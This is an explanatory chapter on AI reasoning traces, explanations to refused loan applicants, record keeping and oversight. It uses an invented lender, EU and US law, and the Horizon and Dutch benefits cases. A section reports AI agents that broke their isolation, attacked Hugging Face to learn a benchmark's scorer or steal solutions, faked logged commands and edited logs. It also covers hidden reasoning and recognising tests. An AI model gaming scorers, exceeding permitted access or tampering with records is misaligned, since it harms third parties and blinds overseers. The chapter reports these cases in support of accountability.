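A dispute in February 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, shows how hard it is to choose the right amount of detail. Anthropic had changed the default display to show a count, such as "Read 3 files", instead of the files' names. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on the discussion site Hacker News that the agent could now work for hours or days and that its output was overwhelming people. Anthropic had tried the new display internally for over a month, and he said most users preferred it.

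Some users disagreed because they had relied on the names to catch mistakes early. One wanted to know within three seconds which files Claude was reading, since in a large business several unrelated sets of files might contain the word "payment". Another also missed the model's reasoning, having often seen the model identify something it needed to look at and then not look at it. This user could interrupt the model only when the reasoning was visible.

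The change caused a more serious problem for a screen-reader user who replied to Boris Cherny. Sighted people can skip text they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. For this user, the count was useless and the "verbose" mode was far too long, so the choice was between "no information" and "all information".

Cherny accepted that the change had "missed the mark" for some people. The team altered verbose mode to show file names without the other details, though he later agreed that they should probably have renamed the mode. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a further change on 17 February, which made the default display show the file or search the agent was currently working on.

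Neither side had figures for how many mistakes people caught with each display. Most users may have preferred the shorter display, but that is weak evidence of how well they supervised the system with it. The complaints came from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how common the problem was.

Anthropic has also turned off summaries of Claude's thinking by default in interactive sessions, though users can restore them. Cherny, writing as bcherny, said that most people do not look at the thinking and that hiding it makes the tool respond faster. But a feature that few people use may still matter a great deal to those who do most of the checking. Biswas and Lin found that questioning was concentrated in a minority of conversations. Among users with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth questioned about 70 per cent of answers or more.

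Suppose the invented lender introduces an agent that collects documents, orders credit files and writes to applicants. If the officer saw only the message "Read 3 documents", they would not know that one belonged to another applicant with the same surname. The officer should see the name and owner of each document as the agent opens it, and approve any letter before the agent sends it.

People who are asked for approval too often may stop checking each request carefully. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Simon Willison that when Claude Code first came out, she read every permission request very carefully and often said no. Few officers could keep that up all day. In April 2026, Anthropic added a command that finds common read-only actions and suggests which ones can go ahead without a request. The lender could similarly let its system open documents without asking but require approval before it sends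 a letter.

Each request also has to show the whole action. The same month, Anthropic fixed a display fault in its transcript that could have made some multi-line commands look like something else. The lender can test its own display by occasionally putting the wrong document in a practice file and recording how many officers stop the agent, and how soon.

### When staff have reasons not to look

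A good display will not help staff who would rather not see what it shows. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its profit-maximising recommendation.

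When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan considers this consistent with wilful ignorance, since people can profit from unfair treatment without feeling responsible if they do not know about it. The avoidance faded when the explanations seemed purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. The invented lender could probably get more officers to read explanations by removing any mention of sex or race, but the officers would then be less likely to notice discrimination.

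If the lender pays officers according to repayments, it should not show evidence of unfair treatment only to officers who choose to click a button. It could show that evidence to everyone, or give it to reviewers whose pay does not depend on the loans. It could also base part of officers' bonuses on how well they catch errors.

Staff may avoid useful explanations even without such a motive. In a second experiment by Chan, participants undervalued explanations that complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. They failed to think through how an explanation would help in each situation they might face. So officers saying they do not need the model's reasoning is weak evidence that it would not help them.

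### Comparing decisions

The lender can compare two displays by assigning applications to them at random and counting correct decisions. Suppose the model is right on 80 of every 100 applications, and officers respond as follows:

| Per 100 applications | Answer only | Answer with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 | 16 |
| All recommendations accepted | 84 | 92 |
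| Over-reliance (share of wrong recommendations accepted) | 60% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

An officer's decision is correct when they accept a right recommendation or reject a wrong one. Officers make 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions when they see only the answer, and 76 + 4 = 80 when they also see the trace. The trace raises acceptance by eight points, and officers may say they like it, but their decisions are no better and over-reliance is much worse. Acceptance and satisfaction scores therefore cannot show that a display works.

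The total also hides two other problems. Officers would get 80 right if they accepted every recommendation without reading anything, so their review adds nothing to accuracy with either display. The number of mistakes stays at 20, but more of them now come from the model. If the model's errors fall mainly on one group, such as self-employed applicants, that group will suffer more of them.

The result also depends on how accurate the model is. If a is the share of recommendations that are right, and officers accept right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, the trace changes the share of correct decisions by

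0.05a − 0.20(1 − a) = 0.25a − 0.20.

This is zero when a is 0.80. If the model is right on 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 70 per cent of self-employed applicants, the trace adds 2.5 correct decisions per 100 in the first group and removes 2.5 per 100 in the second. If the groups are the same size, the effects cancel out, and the lender would wrongly conclude that the trace made no difference to either group.

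The lender needs enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance. With only 20 for each display, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 20-point rise would run from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about 48. The lender would need about 80 wrong recommendations for each display, or 400 applications, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise that size. It would need more if a few officers made most of the decisions, because their habits could dominate the result.

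The lender also has to know which recommendations were wrong. Repayment records can't show whether it was right to refuse someone, so experienced reviewers could judge a sample of applications against the lending policy without seeing the model's output. The lender could also add files with planted errors, but only occasionally, because officers who expect mistakes will read more carefully than usual. It should repeat the comparison after a few months, when officers have got used to the display and may have stopped reading it.

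## Giving customers reasons for decisions

Loan officers can look at a file again or ask for more information, but an applicant may hear from the lender only once, after the decision. The applicant in the example could use her refusal letter to understand why the lender refused her, to contest the decision if it contains a mistake, or to find out what to change before she applies again. One reason will not always serve all three purposes. If the letter says that a missed payment from four years ago counted against her, she can understand that, and she can dispute it if it never happened. But if she did miss the payment, she can't change that before she applies again.

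The raw trace would serve none of these purposes well. It contains two details she would want, the debt that ends in two months and the three addresses, but it doesn't show how much either counted, so she cannot tell whether to wait two months or write to the credit bureau. It also ends with a recommendation to the officer and leaves out anything he considered himself. A trace may also omit something that changed the model's answer, as hint tests have shown.

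### Principal reasons, counterfactuals and procedures

The lender could instead write to her in one of three ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the invented lender might write | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reason | "Your repayments would be 42% of your take-home pay. Our limit is 40%." | Understanding and contesting |
| Counterfactual | "With repayments $50 a month lower, we would have approved the loan." | Changing the outcome |
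| Procedure | "Software compares your income and debts with our limits and recommends a decision. A loan officer then decides." | Knowing whom to ask, and about what |

Principal reasons are the main factors behind a decision. They are short, and an applicant can check them if they include figures. But a lender can make them too vague to check. "Insufficient income", for example, does not tell the applicant which income figure the lender used or how far she was from the limit.

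A counterfactual describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. If the applicant reduces her repayments by x dollars a month, she meets the limit when

(1,050 − x) / 2,500 ≤ 0.40,

so x must be at least 50. She could also meet it with $125 more income a month, with a smaller loan that costs $180 a month, or with the same application in two months' time, when the expiring debt has gone. If the model follows the lender's policy, all four statements are true, but they aren't equally useful. She probably can't raise her income at will, whereas waiting two months costs her little. A lender that mentioned only the income would be accurate and not much help.

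Even a well-chosen counterfactual describes the decision already made, and by the time the applicant reapplies, her income or the lender's policy may have changed. It also doesn't show whether the lender had its facts right. To contest the refusal, she needs to see the $2,500 and $820 figures and know which documents they came from.

A description of the procedure shows her what information the lender used and whether a person was involved. In Kizilcec's grading experiment, explaining the procedure closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied students. But every applicant would receive the same description, so she can't learn from it what happened in her own case. A good refusal letter would probably need a little of all three, along with the figures used and a way to appeal.

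### The right to an explanation in the European Union

A lender with customers in the EU must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If an organisation makes such a decision because a contract requires it or because the person has consented, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

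In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

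An expert appointed by a court in Vienna proposed that the agency give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the agency's account.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. A raw trace sent on its own would probably fail for the same reason, although the case did not involve a language model. The Court added that the complexity of the processing does not excuse an organisation from explaining it.

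The ruling also permits counterfactual explanations, though it does not require them. For profiling like CK's, the Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithfulness. The Court held that if the agency's real profiling had produced a different result from the one it sent CK, the agency would have to explain the difference. So a persuasive account of a process the agency did not use would not be enough.

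Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally denied people access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance for all cases. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case. The applicant may not see everything, but the lender cannot refuse to explain just by claiming that its model is a trade secret.

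These duties may not cover the invented lender, because an officer makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The invented lender's model and officers belong to one organisation, so that ruling doesn't settle the question. But a lender whose officers accept nearly every recommendation within seconds would struggle to argue that a person really decides.

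### The AI Act and the 2026 delay

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. The organisation using an AI system must give them clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the article unchanged by this year's amendments.

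The right covers decisions made "on the basis of" the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. It may therefore still apply when an officer is involved in the decision, whereas under the GDPR an officer's involvement might remove it. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems used to evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

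The date the right takes effect is harder to establish. The Digital Omnibus amendments delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules on classifying Annex III systems, the requirements for those systems and the obligations of the companies involved now apply from 2 December 2027. The rest of the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) also describes a delay to individual obligations and categories of system, but not to the general date.

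Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, because it is not in the chapter that the EU delayed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A customer could argue that being listed in Annex III is enough to make a system high-risk. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until those rules take effect. The amended Act does not expressly resolve this.

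Lenders that already use AI may have another way to avoid the Act's requirements. Under the text that the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the delayed rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. Before the amendments passed, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some sensitive systems could stay outside the Act permanently. Whether a lender's system stays outside will depend largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change. The Omnibus delay does not affect the GDPR's duties, so a lender in the EU should not wait until December 2027 to work out how it will explain refusals.

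### Refusing credit in the United States

American law is more specific about refused loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can comply without saying what would have changed the decision.

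The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it did not accurately describe the actual reason.

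The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the Bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said that it should not enforce or rely on the documents.

The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation of the law but left the Act and the regulation in place. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), from the law firm Venable, suggests that companies record how their policies follow the law itself instead of the withdrawn commentary. It also points out that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lender that stopped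 giving specific reasons because the circulars were withdrawn would be taking a serious legal risk.

### A letter that reads well but misleads

Suppose the invented lender sends its applicant this letter:

> We cannot offer you this loan. Your monthly repayments would be 42 per cent of your take-home pay, and our limit is 40 per cent. We would have approved your application if the repayments had been $50 a month lower.

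The letter is clear and polite, and its figures are right. But its last sentence is false if the model recommended refusal because of the three addresses and the officer accepted the recommendation without checking it.

The applicant acts on the letter's explanation anyway. She borrows $140 from her sister to pay off a debt with two months left, which lowers her repayments to 39.2 per cent of her income. She applies again, and the lender refuses her again. The credit bureau still lists her flat under three spellings because nobody has told her to correct it. A vaguer letter would have seemed less helpful, but it would not have led her to fix the wrong problem.

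The letter also creates difficulties for the lender. US law requires the lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the letter omits one. In the EU, if the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, the letter does not describe the principles actually applied. The applicant now has two letters that are hard to reconcile, and a regulator that found the same pattern in other cases might reasonably ask whether the lender knows how its model works. The letters may also mislead the lender's own managers into thinking that the model was enforcing the 40 per cent limit.

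The answer would be different if the officer had calculated the 42 per cent himself and refused the loan because it was over the limit. The letter would then give his real reason, whatever had influenced the model. So the lender first has to establish whether the officer's reasoning or the model's recommendation determined the outcome. Even if it was the officer's reasoning, the lender should check the promise in the letter's last sentence, because an officer who saw a lower figure might still follow the model's recommendation to refuse.

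### Changing the stated reason and running the decision again

A counterfactual is a prediction, so the lender can test it without access to the trace. The lender changes the factor named in the letter, leaves the rest of the file unchanged, and runs the application through the same version of the model. If the recommendation is still to refuse, the letter is wrong or incomplete.

One changed file is not always enough to identify the real reason. The lender could prepare four versions of the application and run each 20 times, since the model's answers can vary. The table gives three invented sets of results, with the number of refusals in each group of 20:

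| Version of the application | Repayments decide | Addresses decide | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Repayments reduced to 39.2% | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Three addresses replaced by one | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Both changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first set of results supports the explanation in the letter. In the second, lowering the repayments barely changes the recommendations, while correcting the addresses prevents most refusals. With one address and repayments still at 42 per cent, the model recommends approval 17 times out of 20, although the policy calls for refusal. The lender should have someone reassess the application under the policy and find out why the model is not applying the limit, rather than just add "address history" to the letter.

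In the third set, either problem alone is enough for a refusal, but only the version with both changes shows this. The letter would have to mention both problems, if the lender can justify using address history at all.

The edits have to be consistent with each other. If the lender lowers the repayments on the application form but leaves the old figure in the credit file, the model may refuse the loan because the documents conflict. The lender also has to avoid changing two things at once. Removing the $70 debt lowers both the total repayments and the number of debts, and the model might be responding to the number of debts. To avoid this, the lender could keep every debt on the file and lower one monthly payment instead.

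Twenty runs give only a rough answer, because a model that refuses all 20 times could plausibly still approve the same file up to about 14 per cent of the time. At the earlier price of 6 cents a trace, all 80 runs would cost $4.80 per application, plus the cost of reading the file each time and preparing the edits. The lender could afford to rerun every refusal once with the stated factor changed, and keep the full test for appeals and a random sample.

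Passing the test shows that changing the stated factor changes the recommendation, which is what the applicant needs to know if she plans to act on the letter. It doesn't prove that the model reasoned as the letter describes.

### Gaming, confusion and other people's information

Lenders have reason to be cautious about fuller explanations, because a precise counterfactual can help a dishonest applicant deceive them. If she learns from the letter that $125 more income a month would have been enough, she knows how much to add to a forged payslip. She might also move a debt into a relative's name until the lender approves the loan. The expert's proposal in the Dun & Bradstreet case would have revealed more, because the ranges for each factor would have shown how far a figure had to move to earn a better score.

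Whether this outweighs the benefits depends largely on how well the lender checks what applicants tell it. Suppose 100 refused applicants reapply after learning how far they were over the limit. Ninety have reduced their debts, and ten have only hidden them. If the lender earns $300 on each of the 90 loans but loses $4,000 on each of the ten, it loses $13,000 overall. If its checks catch six of the ten, it makes $11,000. The lender can also explain its affordability rules while keeping its fraud checks private.

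Withholding reasons also protects a lender less than it seems to. Someone who submits many slightly different applications can work out the limit for approval from which ones succeed. An honest applicant who applies once cannot, so withholding reasons may hurt her more than it hurts an organised fraudster.

A second objection is that more detail may confuse people. In Kizilcec's study, students lost the benefit of the explanation when they saw all the marks and adjustments, and EU law requires explanations to be concise. This is a good reason to keep the letter short, but not to withhold the details from someone who asks. The lender could put the main reason and the counterfactual first, then offer the underlying figures on request.

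The third concern is the privacy of other people, such as a former partner whose missed payments appear in the file. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this concern much as it treats trade secrets. The authority or court weighs the competing rights, and protecting others should not mean withholding all information from the applicant. Careful wording will often avoid the conflict. "Missed payments on a joint account" gives the applicant something to check without describing anything else the former partner did.

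### How refused customers respond

Kizilcec studied students and Chan studied people playing loan officers, so neither study is a good guide to how refused borrowers would respond to reasons written by an AI. The lender could learn more by randomly assigning its own refused applicants to receive either a letter with the principal reason or one that also gives a tested counterfactual and the figures used. Suppose that 1,000 people receive each letter, and that the lender upholds 10 of the 40 appeals that follow the shorter letter and 24 of the 60 that follow the longer one. The longer letter would have helped 14 more people get a wrong decision reversed, and a larger share of the appeals would have been justified. A manager who counted only appeals would miss this and conclude that the longer letter had caused trouble.

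The lender should also follow both groups for several months to see how many people reapply, how many of them it approves, and how many of those keep up their repayments. If people who act on the counterfactual are still refused, the letters are misleading, even if people were satisfied when they first read them. Both groups would have to receive all the reasons the law requires, so the trial could test only what the lender adds to that minimum.

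## Keeping records, and what is lost without them

An applicant who is refused a loan may appeal months later. By then the credit bureau may have corrected her address history, the lender may have switched to a new model, and the loan officer will have handled thousands of other files. Anyone who wants to know why the model recommended refusal will have to rely on what the lender stored at the time.

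This is a reason to keep traces that nobody normally reads. The invented lender would find it too expensive to read all 100,000 of its traces. If 500 applicants appeal, reading only theirs would take about 75 hours. But the lender can't know in advance which 500 it will need, so it has to keep far more traces than it will read.

### What a usable record contains

| What the lender keeps | For the invented refusal | What someone could find out later |
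|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as the model received them | The application, bank statements and credit file, with one flat under three spellings | Whether the facts were right on the day |
| Instructions and settings | The lending policy given to the model | Whether the model had the right rules |
| Model version | The exact release, not just the product name | Which model to test, and which other decisions it affected |
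| Reasoning trace, or a summary labelled as one | "Also three addresses in two years. Refuse." | Which possible reasons to test |
| Action log | "10:02:13 fetched credit file" | What the system did, and in what order |
| Human decision | The officer's name, decision, reasons and the time | Whether the officer or the model settled the matter |
| Refusal letter | "Our limit is 40 per cent" | Whether the applicant received the real reason |

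To preserve the inputs, the record needs a copy of the credit file rather than a link, because the link will lead to the corrected file once the bureau fixes the addresses. The officer also needs to write down his reasons when he makes the decision. If he writes them after a complaint, they are a rationale, with the same weakness as one from a model.

The model version matters because investigators may want to run the application again. A hosted model may no longer be available by then, so the lender should run its tests while it still can. A lender with an open-weight model can store the weights and the full text the model read and wrote. Researchers could then reproduce most of the internal activity, because applying the same weights to the same text repeats nearly the same calculations.

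### A log that the model does not write

If an AI agent falsely claims to have checked a document, a log of its actions can expose the claim, but only if the agent does not write the log and cannot edit it. The surrounding software should therefore store the log where the agent cannot change it.

One common protection is to give each entry a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

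hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If someone later changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who holds a separate copy of the last hash can then tell that the log was changed. But the hashes can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. For important actions, the lender also needs evidence from the other party, such as the credit bureau's own record that someone requested the file.

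### The cost of keeping everything

Storing the traces costs little, since 100,000 of them at about 2,250 words each would take up less than two gigabytes. The larger problem is the risk of theft. A thief who copied the archive would get every applicant's finances, the model's guesses about each applicant, and details about former partners and relatives. The lender can reduce that risk by encrypting the archive, limiting who can open it and recording each time someone does.

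An organisation can also delete records on a schedule, but some laws limit how long it can keep them and others require it to keep them. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and other recorded information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That information might include a reasoning trace that a loan officer read.

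A random sample of traces is enough for studying the model, but it will rarely include the trace needed to settle an individual case. Suppose the invented lender keeps every trace for 25 months and then only a random 5 per cent. If one trace in 100 mentions address history, an auditor would still find about 50 examples among the 5,000 that remain. But if an applicant complained in the third year, there would be only a one in 20 chance that the lender still had her trace.

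### What written reasoning added after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the disclosure on 16 July but did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

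OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

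The agents' reasoning changed the explanation of why they attacked. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and concluded that they aimed to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 per cent mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Hugging Face was therefore partly right, but it could not have identified the more common motive from its evidence. An AI model sorted the motives, and the researchers did not have time to check its work carefully.

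The transcripts also showed a mistaken belief behind the whole effort. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon found another way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Someone who saw only the break-in would have had little reason to suspect this, and might have tried to hide the solutions better instead of removing the impossible tasks.

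Actions alone also don't show whether an agent misunderstood its permissions or knew it was exceeding them. Here the reasoning was often explicit. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. The first problem calls for different training, but the second might need only a reporting channel.

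Recorded reasoning can also explain why an agent decided not to act, a decision that often leaves nothing in an action log. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for consent. One refused because it considered the email manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. An action log might have shown only that nobody sent an email.

Still, actions are sometimes revealing even without a record of the reasoning behind them. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the attackers sent to the company's cloud systems had been set to simulate the change without making it, which suggests caution.

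### Where the records left doubt

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained actions that the agents had faked. They had tampered with the software that carried out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones.

Some agents also edited or deleted the logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded them separately. Separate recording could not prevent false information from entering the transcripts in the first place. The transcripts did include the steps agents took to set up the fakes, which is one reason to keep the whole sequence and not just the final actions.

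The records also needed to be complete. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 selected transcripts, which covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The researchers learnt of the successful fakes only on their third visit, when they had a much fuller set. Even then, the actions had no timestamps, so the researchers had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. A deploying organisation can easily avoid both problems if it decides what to record before anything goes wrong.

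Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they spent roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The same model had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes, and its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

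What the agents left unwritten is harder to interpret. The searches found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people. Hint tests have shown that models often omit things that influenced them, so the scarcity of these signs is weak evidence that the agents weren't trying. But the agents wrote freely about faking transcripts to fool the scorer, and did not seem to worry that it might read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. If so, these agents probably wrote more candidly than a model that had learnt to make its reasoning look acceptable.

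The researchers could not settle such questions by experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and limited how much raw reasoning the researchers could quote, though the two sides agreed on the questions. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, which would require records only the developer has.

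### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Hugging Face investigators had the agents' reasoning within weeks. Two older cases, neither involving a language model, show what can happen when people wait years for an explanation.

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, it used a self-learning risk model to help choose which applications to check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that an official then reviewed each flagged application but was not told why the model had given it a high score. The official therefore could not judge whether the model had a good reason for selecting it.

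One factor in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

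### Horizon and the Post Office

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. Sub-postmasters were self-employed and ran most of the branches, and many used their savings to cover losses that had never happened. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, most of them after private prosecutions by the Post Office.

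A sub-postmaster who suspected a fault could see the shortfall on the screen but not what had produced it. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the detailed records. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants therefore had to challenge the system with evidence held mainly by the organisation prosecuting them.

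In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more in May 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and that at least 13 may have taken their own lives because of what happened.

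### How much of the harm came from hidden working

The two cases show four separate losses:

| What people lost | Dutch benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Reviewers could not see that nationality had raised a score | Branch staff saw a shortfall but not the fault behind it |
| Contestation | Parents often did not know which payment or document was in dispute | Defendants could not get the data they needed to challenge the accounts |
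| Learning | Officials treated a shared problem as thousands of individual ones | Many sub-postmasters heard that nobody else had the problem |
| Assigning responsibility | It took a parliamentary inquiry to trace decisions across several institutions | Evidence of who knew about the bugs emerged years later |

Much of the damage in the Dutch case came from an all-or-nothing rule rather than from opaque software. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €500, she could owe €10,000. Even a perfect explanation of her risk score would not have reduced that debt.

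People selected some of the victims without the risk model. In 2014, a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childcare agency. The administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so parents who managed to appeal often lost. Opacity probably affected who came under suspicion and delayed the discovery of discrimination, but the policy did more to determine how badly families suffered.

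Secrecy did more of the damage at the Post Office, because the prosecutions depended on the claim that Horizon's figures were right. Horizon was ordinary software whose faults engineers could investigate, and Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. But the people who controlled this information had reasons to protect the system. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and it could recover money from the people it accused. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of a meeting about Horizon problems.

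Better records would therefore have helped most if somebody outside the organisation had been entitled to see them. The invented lender, too, could store every trace and still ignore 50 complaints about misspelt addresses if its managers dismissed each one as an excuse. An independent reviewer with access to the complaints and the traces would have a much better chance of finding the pattern.

### Who answers for a system nobody can read

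Investigators could eventually find the faults in Horizon, but a future AI system might leave them much less evidence. In *Suspicious Minds*, published by Lawfare in November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder to scrutinize. They begin with the year's incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

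The law partly supports this concern. As Just Security explains, criminal liability generally requires a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act. For an AI system, that would normally mean the state of mind of the people who built or used it. If the invented lender's managers had read dozens of traces in which the model counted religion against applicants, and had done nothing, they could hardly claim to be surprised by the discrimination. If the model wrote nothing anyone could understand, they might truthfully say they had no warning. A law that punished only those who knew would therefore give managers a reason to prefer a model whose reasoning they couldn't read.

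The evidence available to investigators may also get worse. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, reports on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. It concludes that current methods for auditing AI systems, monitoring them and investigating incidents depend on conditions that are likely to deteriorate unless someone acts. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, counts more than 20 ways this could happen. For example, models might reason in hidden internal states, or recognise tests and behave differently in them. Traces have already become less informative in some recent models. Developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed until an investigator needs the missing evidence.

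The same summary also gives reasons not to overstate the danger. It describes current methods as largely working well. The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning, and about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards that can block or reverse them, would be enough to prevent harm. If such monitoring is enough, losing the trace would matter less.

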